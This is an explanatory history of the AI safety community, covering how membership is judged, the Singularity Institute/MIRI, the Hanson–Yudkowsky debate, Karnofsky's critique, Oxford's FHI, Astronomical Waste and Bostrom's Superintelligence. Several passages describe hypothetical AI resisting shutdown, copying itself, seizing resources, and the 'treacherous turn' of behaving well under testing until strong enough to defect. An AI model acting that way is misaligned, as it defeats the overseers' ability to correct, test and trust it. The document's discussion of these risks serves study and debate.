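# Research lineages and institutions usually counted as the AI safety camp

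## What the AI safety camp is and how membership is judged

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many people use the term only for work on severe or catastrophic harm from advanced systems, including human extinction. The "AI safety camp" means the people and institutions that observers usually group under that name, whether or not they accept the label. Observers tend to name the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford first. They then add the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, nonprofit laboratories such as Redwood Research, the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and, since 2023, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

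The AI safety camp has no formal membership, no licence, and no professional body that could expel anyone. The closest thing to a membership list is in *AI Safety and Neighboring Communities*, a guide for newcomers by the machine learning researcher Sam Bowman (2022). The guide lists thirteen people and seven institutions that he considered the core community. Bowman warned that the list was subjective and contentious, and a reader replied with three more names.

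AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue what their designers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The rationalist community formed around the blogs *Overcoming Bias* and *LessWrong* and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early author on the dangers of AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and careers can do the most good, and longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. People often hold these commitments together, but none requires the others. Bowman thought longtermism had no deep connection to AI safety because, if the usual estimates of the danger are right, a catastrophe would strike people who are alive now, and almost any ethical theory would object to that.

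Observers usually contrast the safety camp with the AI ethics camp, whose members focus on bias, accountability and the harms of systems already in use. The ethics camp's best-known venue is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT).

### Four tests

People who place someone inside or outside the safety camp rely, mostly without saying so, on one of four tests.

One test is what problem the person works on. This depends on how AI safety is defined, and definitions differ a good deal, so the test is less objective than it sounds. Bowman meant the project of keeping AI progress from leading to a civilisation-ending catastrophe. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm, which leaves deliberate attacks to the separate field of AI security. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann,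 Galeev and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments, universities and civil society, covers only technical research on general-purpose AI, which excludes self-driving cars and policy research. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, proposes a broad definition, the absence of harm to people or the environment from anything a system does.

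Another way to judge membership is by a person's funder or employer. Funding is relevant because effective altruism (EA) has heavily influenced the field's course, according to *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), and Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) is the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety work. But a grant shows only that a funder liked a project, which is little evidence of what the recipient believes.

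A third test is where a person publishes and with whom. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024) treat the camp as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's essay *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. By this test, someone who has never posted on the Alignment Forum, the website where many of these researchers discuss their work, can look like an outsider even if she works on closely related problems.

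Finally, membership can be judged by what people call themselves, but the available labels are poor. Bowman called "AI safety" the most common name for the project but also an extremely vague one. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) object to both camps' names. They argue that "ethics" cannot distinguish longtermism's opponents, because longtermism is itself a position in ethics, and that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased police system does not threaten the safety of the people it misidentifies. Political attacks on effective altruism are another reason to be careful with labels.

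### Four people

Four hypothetical people work in AI. The first is a professor of adversarial robustness, paid by a university and a public research council, who studies how models fail when someone tampers with their inputs. The second is an evaluator who tests new models at a nonprofit, and the third is a lawyer who drafts rules for those models at a governance institute. Coefficient Giving supports both organizations. The fourth is an engineer who trains chat models at a frontier AI company, one of the firms that build the most capable general-purpose systems.

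| | Problem | Funder or employer | Publications and co-authors | Own label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | Depends on the model she studies | Outside | Outside | "Security" |
| Evaluator | Inside | Inside | Inside on forums, hard to find at conferences | "AI safety" |
| Engineer | Inside, if training for good behaviour counts | Employer inside, money outside | Often nothing to judge | Either |
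| Lawyer | Depends on whether policy counts | Inside | Mostly outside | "AI governance" |

Whether the professor counts as a safety researcher can depend on which kind of model she studies. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) sorts tens of thousands of conference papers and gives rules for doubtful cases. Under those rules, adversarial robustness is "reliability" when the model is a narrow image classifier and "safety" when it is a large language model or an agent. The professor could therefore join the field by applying the same methods to a different model. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* would exclude her work in either case, because its definition of safety concerns settings without an attacker. Her conferences are weak evidence, since they publish safety papers too, but her co-authors are security researchers, which counts against her membership.

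The evaluator comes closest to meeting every criterion for membership. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and Casper and colleagues describe evaluations and audits, especially by third parties, as an emerging pillar of risk management. But a search of conference proceedings would turn up little work like hers. Silva and Oduro counted 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations among 2,182 safety papers. Such results often appear elsewhere, including in the documents that companies release with their models. Her membership also depends on what she tests. If she used the same skills to measure racial bias in the same chat model, her work would count as AI ethics under Silva and Oduro's rules, unless she presented the bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models.

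An engineer adjusts a chat model using human ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. This counts as alignment under Casper and colleagues' definition, which covers any change to an AI that makes it meet intended behaviour, goals and values. It also helps make the model something people will pay for. Her employer may well be on Bowman's list of core institutions, although her salary comes from customers and investors rather than EA donors. Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined student who reads *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, joins a technology company to build language models, and follows the community's safety papers in her spare time. A colleague could do identical work without having read any of these. Judging membership by research topic or employer would miss this difference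 in whom they read and talk to.

The field's own documents conflict on whether the lawyer counts as a member. Casper and colleagues declare policy research out of scope, yet their list of contributors includes people from GovAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. Bowman called long-term AI governance "arguably a subset" of safety work that needs very different skills. Silva and Oduro list governance as a topic under both safety and ethics. Under the money test, the lawyer clearly counts, even if she has never read a paper on alignment.

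An observer who follows grants will therefore include more policy work and less university work in the camp than one who goes by research topic. Neither is wrong, because they are using different criteria, but a statement that someone "belongs to AI safety" means little until the speaker says which criterion they are using.

### The Safety Conception

Even on its own, the problem test gives no stable answer as long as people disagree about which harms count. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that all harms should count. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on bias, misinformation, privacy and surveillance then counts as much as work on bioterrorism or runaway systems.

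Even this wide definition of AI safety would exclude part of what the AI ethics camp does. Questions about who may legitimately hold power over AI are not mainly about harm, and neither is the case for transparency as something valuable in itself. Work on accountability often seeks justice for people whom a system has already harmed, rather than to prevent the next harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many safety researchers to agree with the definition but act against it. They describe this gap using the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between the *manifest* concept, which people take themselves to be using, and the *operative* concept, which determines how they apply the word. A grant-maker who says safety means preventing harm from AI, but rejects every proposal on biased hiring software as off topic, has a wide manifest concept and a narrow operative one.

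The evidence cited for the wide manifest concept is weaker than it looks, because all three sources are already narrower than the Safety Conception. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, which leaves out deliberate misuse. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology defines AI safety as an area of machine learning research, which excludes lawyers and philosophers. The US AI Safety Institute referred to the risks of advanced AI, and so left out simple systems.

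They do better at describing how the field works in practice, where they find two ways it narrows itself. The more common is to tie safety to catastrophic harm from future systems. MIRI justified early research by pointing to incentives that "catastrophically conflict" with human wishes. The Alignment Forum explains its existence by the possibility that misaligned AI is the greatest risk civilisation has faced, and a 2021 agenda paper by researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI emphasised long-term and long-tail risks. The other is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that looks for hazards in engineered systems and estimates their likelihood. This excludes work that doesn't use engineering methods, such as arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power, or proposals to license large training runs.

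These statements are a selection, and some need interpretation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini read the researcher Richard Ngo's phrase "AGI safety" as a name for the whole field, though he could have meant one part of it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly human breadth.) Company policy is stronger evidence because it governs what people do. Silva and Oduro report that the safety frameworks of frontier companies converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most contain no trigger for discriminatory harm. They name Nvidia and Cohere as the exceptions.

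Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the wide concept of AI safety by considering two purposes the concept should serve, which are to explain why the field's central projects belong together and to help reduce harm. On the first purpose, they point out that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special link to catastrophe. A language model produces hate speech and bomb instructions for the same reason, because its training text contained both. Some catastrophic scenarios, such as the slow ruin of democratic politics, are larger versions of harms that the ethics camp already studies.

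These critics' best point is about gatekeeping. If two papers report similar experiments, a field concerned only with future catastrophe will admit the one whose introduction mentions it. That rewards people who already share the outlook, and it lets a company talk about distant dangers while resisting rules for its present products. The critics conclude that the two kinds of research should share conferences, that companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders should support work that never mentions existential risk.

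One worry is that research on catastrophe would lose priority in such a large field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced more expected harm than the alternatives, and they think it should come first only in that case. They suspect that it doesn't reduce more harm, but they don't argue for this. Their reply holds for the community they imagine, which ranks every project by expected harm reduction. But they built that ranking into the scenario, so it doesn't show how a real field with such a broad name would set its priorities. A real field might simply follow whichever harms were in the news.

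I think the strongest reason for a narrower concept lies elsewhere.

 

A field's name should separate its work from what companies would do anyway, and nearly every product improvement reduces some harm. A more accurate model, for example, gives less bad medical advice. Silva and Oduro, who object strongly to the neglect of racial harm, still kept a separate class for general reliability work so that ordinary product improvements would not count as safety research. The Safety Conception relies on the word "aims" to exclude such improvements, but researchers can easily declare an aim. Two robustness papers with the same experiments could be classified differently because their introductions state different aims, which is the fault Harding and Kirk-Giannini found in the catastrophic definition. This helps their opponents less than they might hope, because a rule that excludes ordinary product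 improvement does not justify excluding research on racial bias, which a company can easily neglect while its models get better at everything it sells.

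## The Singularity Institute and its online community, 2000 to 2013

MIRI, the first name on most lists of the safety camp, began as an attempt to build a superhuman AI. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The "singularity" is a hypothetical point when technological progress becomes too fast for humans to follow, an idea that the writer Vernor Vinge popularised in a 1993 essay. The institute's official purpose, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky, then twenty, had been writing about the singularity since he was seventeen. He circulated his plans on the mailing lists of transhumanists, who hope to overcome the limits of human biology with technology.

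### From building superintelligence to fearing it

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, even once it can make its own real-world plans. He called getting a particular decision right a problem of "content", building an AI that can learn what is friendly a problem of "acquisition", and building one that wants to learn it a problem of "structure". He thought structure mattered most because programmers would almost certainly make mistakes about content, and an AI with the right structure would help correct them.

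Yudkowsky took his standard of caution from engineering. A cautious investor in a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky argued that designers of Friendly AI should think like the engineer and assume that an AI could reach superintelligence within weeks or hours, that it could command advanced nanotechnology, and that nobody could switch off a first version that went wrong. He also thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome.

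The book is still hopeful. The first self-improving AI could have almost absolute physical power over the world, and Yudkowsky wanted it to act as a "Transition Guide" that brought humanity safely through the transition. It might then become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for all the matter in human space, which would make it physically impossible to harm people without their consent. He mentions sceptics who imagine an AI that converts the solar system into computers to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and kills everyone in the process. He answered that every listener recognises this behaviour as unfriendly, and that if an AI fully understood the judgement those listeners were using, its designers might not need to compromise at all.

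Within a few years the institute had adopted the sceptics' view. The *Timeline* places the change between 2000 and 2003, when Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

Yudkowsky's next proposal, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), was that a powerful AI should aim for "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and had grown up further together. The AI would act on people's extrapolated wishes only where those wishes agreed. Burden calls this a design philosophy rather than a blueprint, and points out that it leaves open how much agreement would be enough. Yudkowsky did not think that defining friendliness was the main difficulty. An AI that rewrites itself must also keep its goals intact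 through every rewrite, a technical problem that nobody had solved.

By 2008 Yudkowsky was presenting the danger of AI to an academic audience, in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume co-edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The chapter separates technical failure, in which an AI does not work as its builders expect, from philosophical failure, in which they succeed in building the wrong thing. Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a story, probably apocryphal, about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks and found that it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He also warned against the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", the assumption that a powerful intelligence will do something merely because it could. Anyone arguing that AI will be dangerous therefore has to explain why it would choose to do harm, as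 well as why it would be able to.

### The core argument

The group's explanation had several parts, and not all of them came from Yudkowsky.

The argument starts with recursive self-improvement. The statistician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could then design a still better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. Progress dies out if each improvement leads on average to slightly less than one further improvement, but grows without any outside push if the average is slightly more than one. A small difference in ability could therefore determine whether a program stalls or rapidly surpasses its makers.

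A very capable mind need not have good intentions. Bostrom later named this idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could be brilliant at making paperclips and care about nothing else. The main opposing view is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and feel moved to do it. Yudkowsky later challenged the economist Bryan Caplan, a critic of the argument, to say which premise he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the wording too full of jargon to judge.

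The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason to expect an AI with a strange goal to be harmful. Omohundro (2008) considered a robot whose only purpose is to play chess, and argued that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program these tendencies, because they follow from pursuing almost any goal.

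The case of shutdown shows why. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and a 10 per cent chance if someone turns it off. An action that lowers the probability of shutdown from 100 per cent to 50 per cent raises its chance of success by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 40 percentage points. A system that maximises its chance of success will take that action unless the action also lowers that chance by more than 40 points in some other way. The goal affects this calculation only through the gap between 0.9 and 0.1, which is positive whether the goal is to play chess, make paperclips or research cancer. Gaining money or computing power, or preventing changes to the goal, would also raise the chance of success in each case.

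The argument also depends on a claim about human values, since orthogonality shows only that a bad goal is possible. The institute held that only a small fraction of possible goals are good. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) drew on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that what humans want is complex and difficult to specify. If designers leave out part of it, the system will pursue the rest at the expense of what they omitted. Yudkowsky's best-known summary is that the AI does not hate you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else.

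The argument is weakest in its picture of the machine. Omohundro's reasoning applies to a system that has lasting goals about the world, foresees its own shutdown and acts consistently to maximise its chance of success. Burden observes that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, do not obviously behave that way. Human-level intelligence evidently doesn't require such behaviour, and it is an open question whether superintelligence would. The speed of takeoff also matters. If progress is gradual, a badly designed AI is one hazard among many, in a world where people and other machines can respond, whereas after a sudden takeoff the first such AI may face no effective opposition.

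### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought a sudden local takeoff was unlikely. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in November and December 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog Hanson had started two years earlier. In the collected debate, Hanson opens with a parable about investment. Some tools help to improve other tools, and these relations can form loops. He imagines a company, UberTool, that promises to refine such a set of tools in private until it can outcompete the rest of the economy, and he asks what would persuade an investor to believe it.

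He based his own answer on economic history. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but neither let one small group grow while everyone else stood still, because others learn of inventions and copy them, and even the most advanced producers depend on trade. He also doubted that intelligence was one thing that a single insight could unlock. He thought it depended on many modest improvements and a large store of knowledge, and that one team could not accumulate these faster than the rest of the world.

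Yudkowsky replied that all of this history involved human brains of roughly fixed design. People had improved their tools, institutions and knowledge, but had never been able to redesign their own brains. An AI that could redesign itself would be able to use each improvement to make further ones, so earlier growth rates would be a poor guide to what followed. He cited human evolution as a precedent. Human brains are a few times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in general plan, yet humans can do far more. He also did not expect AI projects to trade their advances easily, since a component from one design may be useless in another.

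No software yet did a substantial part of its own development, so neither man could test his position. Hanson had better precedents, though Yudkowsky gave a reason why they might not be comparable. The institute later published the exchange as a book, along with a paper by Yudkowsky that treats the dispute as a question about the returns on using intelligence to produce more intelligence. This is a better question than whether a takeoff "could" happen because it is about quantities.

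### Blogs, fan fiction and summits

The debate took place on a blog about human bias because the institute found many of its recruits there. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute lacked an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned a book on rationality to attract talent. He wrote it as a long series of posts, the Sequences, which he began on *Overcoming Bias* and completed in April 2009. In February 2009 he set up *LessWrong*, a community blog where readers could write their own posts. The Visiting Fellows programme began the same year and brought people to work with the institute for several weeks. Many had first heard of it through *LessWrong*.

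From 2010 Yudkowsky also published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial in which Harry reasons like a scientist. At least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had discovered it through this story.

The institute reached a different public through the Singularity Summit, which it first held at Stanford University in May 2006 and repeated every year until 2012. The technology investor Peter Thiel had just matched up to $100,000 in donations, and he joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, helped to match up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–11. In a published exchange with a sceptical evaluator, GiveWell (2011), Tallinn called the Summit a valuable venue for spreading these ideas and asked for more practical research, such as "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it departed from expected behaviour. The Summit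 also helped to interest the philosopher David Chalmers, whose article on the singularity drew 26 commentaries. Chalmers replied to them at length in *The Singularity*, and by then other academic philosophers were debating the argument too.

Attending the institute's Summits or giving it money did not necessarily mean agreeing with its views. Thiel appeared to want faster innovation in general, and Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who spoke at the Summits, trusted transparency and strong institutions more than any theory of friendliness. Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research from 2007, helped start OpenCog, a project to build general AI, while he was there, and later wrote that the pursuit of Friendly AI was misguided.

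### Karnofsky's critique and the reforms

The most influential outside review came from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell, which advises donors on where their money will do the most good. GiveWell (2010) had already called the risks of AI enormous and regretted that so many people laughed them off, but did not consider the institute a strong choice for donors. When Karnofsky (2011) asked the institute's staff what they were doing, they first listed a plan to assemble experts to sort out the academic literature on topics such as diet.

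In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute on *LessWrong*. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a superintelligence, written what looked like an airtight argument for its friendliness, and had a hundred of the world's best-qualified people check it. Even then, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent, because he thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

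Karnofsky thought there was a safer way to build advanced AI. He called software like Google Maps a "tool" because it calculates the best route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to follow it. An "agent" makes the same sort of calculation and then carries out the result. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so he expected advanced AI to be usable as a tool and accused the institute of ignoring the possibility. Like Hanson, he doubted that progress would come in a sudden jump. He thought specialised systems might first change the world so much that any theory of friendliness from 2012 would be useless.

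Karnofsky also thought poorly of the organisation itself. It had few impressive endorsements, and its supporters claimed to be unusually rational but lacked the achievements to show it. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. Karnofsky advised donors to withhold their money. He also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving humanity justified a donation. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied on this argument. The institute's leaders did not rely on it, because they thought the chance was far from tiny.

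Yudkowsky replied that advice from a superhuman tool could be as dangerous as action by an agent. If the tool recommended a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people could not work out what the resulting protein would do, so they would have to either trust the answer or discard it. A program that selects its answers for predictive accuracy might predict that a patient will certainly die soon, and the prediction could come true because he reads it and kills himself. Yudkowsky added that much software, such as trading programs, already acted without human approval. A system administrator commented under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that when a program answers a question reliably, he gives it the power to act, because checking each answer is tedious. Commercial AI has since followed a similar path. Language models first reached the public mainly as programs that answered questions,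 and companies then connected them to other software and let them carry out tasks.

Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, conceded much more. He considered Karnofsky's complaints either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered in its writing. On takeoff, he argued that machines that people can copy and modify cheaply would come to dominate the economy even without an intelligence explosion, and that they would not necessarily do what people like. If hardware was plentiful when the software arrived, one AI could become billions as fast as it could be copied. Hanson's objection is weaker against this version than against the original, but this version makes it harder to argue that everything depends on the first machine.

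The reforms were already under way. Amy Willey Labenz, an intern, had discovered the theft in November 2009 and was the institute's chief compliance officer by the end of that year. The institute consolidated its bank accounts and had three or four people check them regularly. Muehlhauser joined the institute as an intern in April 2011 and was running it by November. He wrote that he read what experts recommended, consulted people who had solved the same problem, and followed their advice. When he called the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it.

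The institute then gave up most of its public activities. In 2012 its rationality training passed to a separate body, the Center for Applied Rationality, and in December Singularity University bought the Summit. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013, though Burden dates the change to 2012. The research MIRI would later call agent foundations began in this period. The institute held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November 2012. Strategy meeting notes from Open Philanthropy (2013) show Yudkowsky preparing a list of open problems in Friendly AI and Paul Christiano, a young mathematician, developing a result from that workshop.

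The change looks like a response to Karnofsky, who had complained that the institute spent too little time on theory. Muehlhauser's account suggests that it was also the next stage of an existing plan. A research team needed at least a few million dollars a year and enough capable mathematicians, and the institute had used the blogs and summits to find both.

### What came from the institute

Astral Codex Ten, a blog with close ties to *LessWrong*, says AI safety started with "a few weird transhumanists" in the early 2000s. This is a fair account of one lineage. The institute combined the older idea of an intelligence explosion with a theory of goals, and turned the result into a research problem that others could work on. Later alignment researchers inherited the worry about badly specified goals and resistance to shutdown, and for many years they did much of their arguing on *LessWrong*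 and the Alignment Forum, which grew out of it. Christiano went on to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and Tallinn became one of the field's main private donors.

The institute's argument also had other sources. Good had described the intelligence explosion decades earlier, Omohundro derived his account of AI drives from the mathematics of rational choice, and Bostrom worked from his own institute at Oxford. Much of the rest of today's AI safety camp has a separate origin. Machine learning researchers could begin studying accidents and unreliable systems without a theory of superintelligence. The institute's name for its subject, "Friendly AI", fell out of use.

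Holden Karnofsky, who had advised donors not to give to the Singularity Institute, later helped found Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the institute, which had by then been renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

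## Existential-risk centres and the spread of the name AI safety, 2005 to 2015

While the Singularity Institute argued its case on blogs and at summits, the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to make the same worry a subject for university research. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) followed at Cambridge in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit in the Boston area, in 2014. In January 2015 FLI persuaded many of the best-known AI researchers to sign a letter calling for work on keeping AI beneficial.

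### The Oxford institute

FHI began as a three-year project. Its first money came from James Martin, a writer on computing who had funded a new interdisciplinary school at Oxford. The school gave FHI £1.3m between 2006 and 2012, according to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Sandberg was a long-serving member and admits he is not impartial. Bostrom hired philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists, but in the early years he could pay only three researchers besides himself.

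AI was not yet the main subject at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Its first large project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement, and its members sometimes worked on less relevant topics to bring in money. They did more for the study of catastrophe in 2008, with the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* and a conference where Yudkowsky spoke. *Overcoming Bias*, where he debated Robin Hanson that year, had started in 2006 as a group blog connected with FHI.

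FHI turned to AI with a conference in January 2011. Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke there, and Bostrom circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. FHI then hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical safety.

Armstrong had already been studying how to stop an AI from resisting shutdown. If its designers make shutdown very rewarding, it will try to get someone to switch it off. In 2010 Armstrong proposed making the system indifferent between running and being off. As Burden explains, this fails too, because the system can then take wild risks and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly. Armstrong later wrote a paper on the problem with three researchers from MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute. The paper introduced the term "corrigibility" for the missing property, which is that a system's overseers can correct it.

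Eric Drexler, an FHI researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, disagreed with colleagues who pictured advanced AI as a single agent pursuing a goal. He argued in 2019 that engineers would more probably build many specialised AI services, and that these could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence. His view was close to Holden Karnofsky's case for "tool" AI.

### Astronomical Waste

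Two years before he founded FHI, Bostrom argued that such research should come before almost anything else. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by arguing that every year of delay in settling space means some worthwhile lives will never be lived, because stars are already burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support them.

He estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. A very advanced civilisation might get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and simulating a human mind takes perhaps 10¹⁷. The total would be enough to simulate 10³⁸ minds at a time. If each mind lives for about a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. Even if simulations are not people, ten billion biological humans around each star would still mean a loss of more than 10¹³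 lives per second.

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speeding up progress, even though delay is so wasteful, because a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, one extra percentage point of survival chance is worth ten million years. A fifty-year pause would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than five millionths of a percentage point. Bostrom advised utilitarians who want to maximise total welfare to "Minimize existential risk!" He coined "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay, but many later writers use it for the loss from extinction, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term.

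The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the ethics but disputes the arithmetic. His paper *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model in which every century of human life has value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is 20 per cent, which many people worried about extinction consider realistic, the future is worth only four times the value of one century.

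Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of survival rises by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the expected centuries after it. The product is *fv*, so even removing this century's risk entirely is worth no more than one century of human life. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove but less of a future to save, and the two effects cancel out.

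In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) criticises a later calculation of Bostrom's on related grounds. Bostrom had valued a cut of one millionth of a percentage point in extinction risk at a hundred million lives, assuming that humanity could otherwise last a billion years on Earth. But even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long requires an extinction risk below about two in a million in every century. The reduction Bostrom presented as tiny was therefore enormous, and people not yet born would have to achieve most of it.

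The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant, because humanity may be passing through a "time of perils" after which it will be much safer. In Thorstad's model, if the danger lasts two centuries at 20 per cent and then falls to 0.01 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries, but only a tenth of one century if the danger lasts fifty centuries. Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting such a drop, growing wisdom and richer societies spending more on safety, are weak. He leaves aside the reason most relevant here, that a well-designed superintelligence might end the dangerous period.

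A defender of Bostrom doesn't have to be confident that humanity will reach lasting safety. If two dangerous centuries are followed by an expected ten million safe ones, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds an expected 160,000 centuries, or 1,600 for someone who gives that scenario a one per cent chance. This answers the arithmetical objection, but it makes the conclusion depend on a small probability of an enormous benefit, which many people think is a poor basis for decisions. It also narrows the argument, which now supports only helping humanity through a particular transition to lasting safety, rather than reducing any extinction risk at any time.

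The 2003 paper already made an exception for someone who cares only about people who exist anyway. That person has a reason to hurry, because those people will die of old age unless technology saves them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk this reasoning would justify. If people now have 40 years left on average and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. Bostrom leaves future generations out of this calculation and does not offer it as a complete verdict. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, still calls the paper's support for faster AI abhorrent.

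### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but its chapter on AI kept growing and became *Superintelligence* (2014). Readers of *LessWrong* already knew much of its content, including the intelligence explosion, the independence of intelligence and goals, and the tendency to seek self-preservation and resources. Burden describes the book as the culmination of that earlier period. The book mostly added structure. Bostrom compared different routes to superintelligence, asked whether the first project to reach it could dominate all the others, and sorted the possible safeguards into those that limit what a system can do and those that shape its goals.

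The book also explained why simple safeguards fail. Suppose an AI must make exactly one million paperclips and then stop. After making them, it can never be completely sure it counted correctly, so it counts again, and then builds more equipment to count with. Bostrom called this failure, in which a limited goal leads to an unlimited demand for resources, "infrastructure profusion". His "treacherous turn" is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on testing. A weak AI with bad goals has good reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop cooperating, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what it will do later.

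The book became a bestseller, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. AI researchers disagreed about it. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, endorsed it. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ernest Davis of New York University reviewed the book in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and doubted that it was so hard to give a machine acceptable ethics. He suggested that its designers could name some admirable people, now dead, and forbid it to do anything those people would have seriously disapproved of. Bostrom had anticipated this kind of proposal, arguing that a machine may understand what they would have disapproved of without having the goal of avoiding it.

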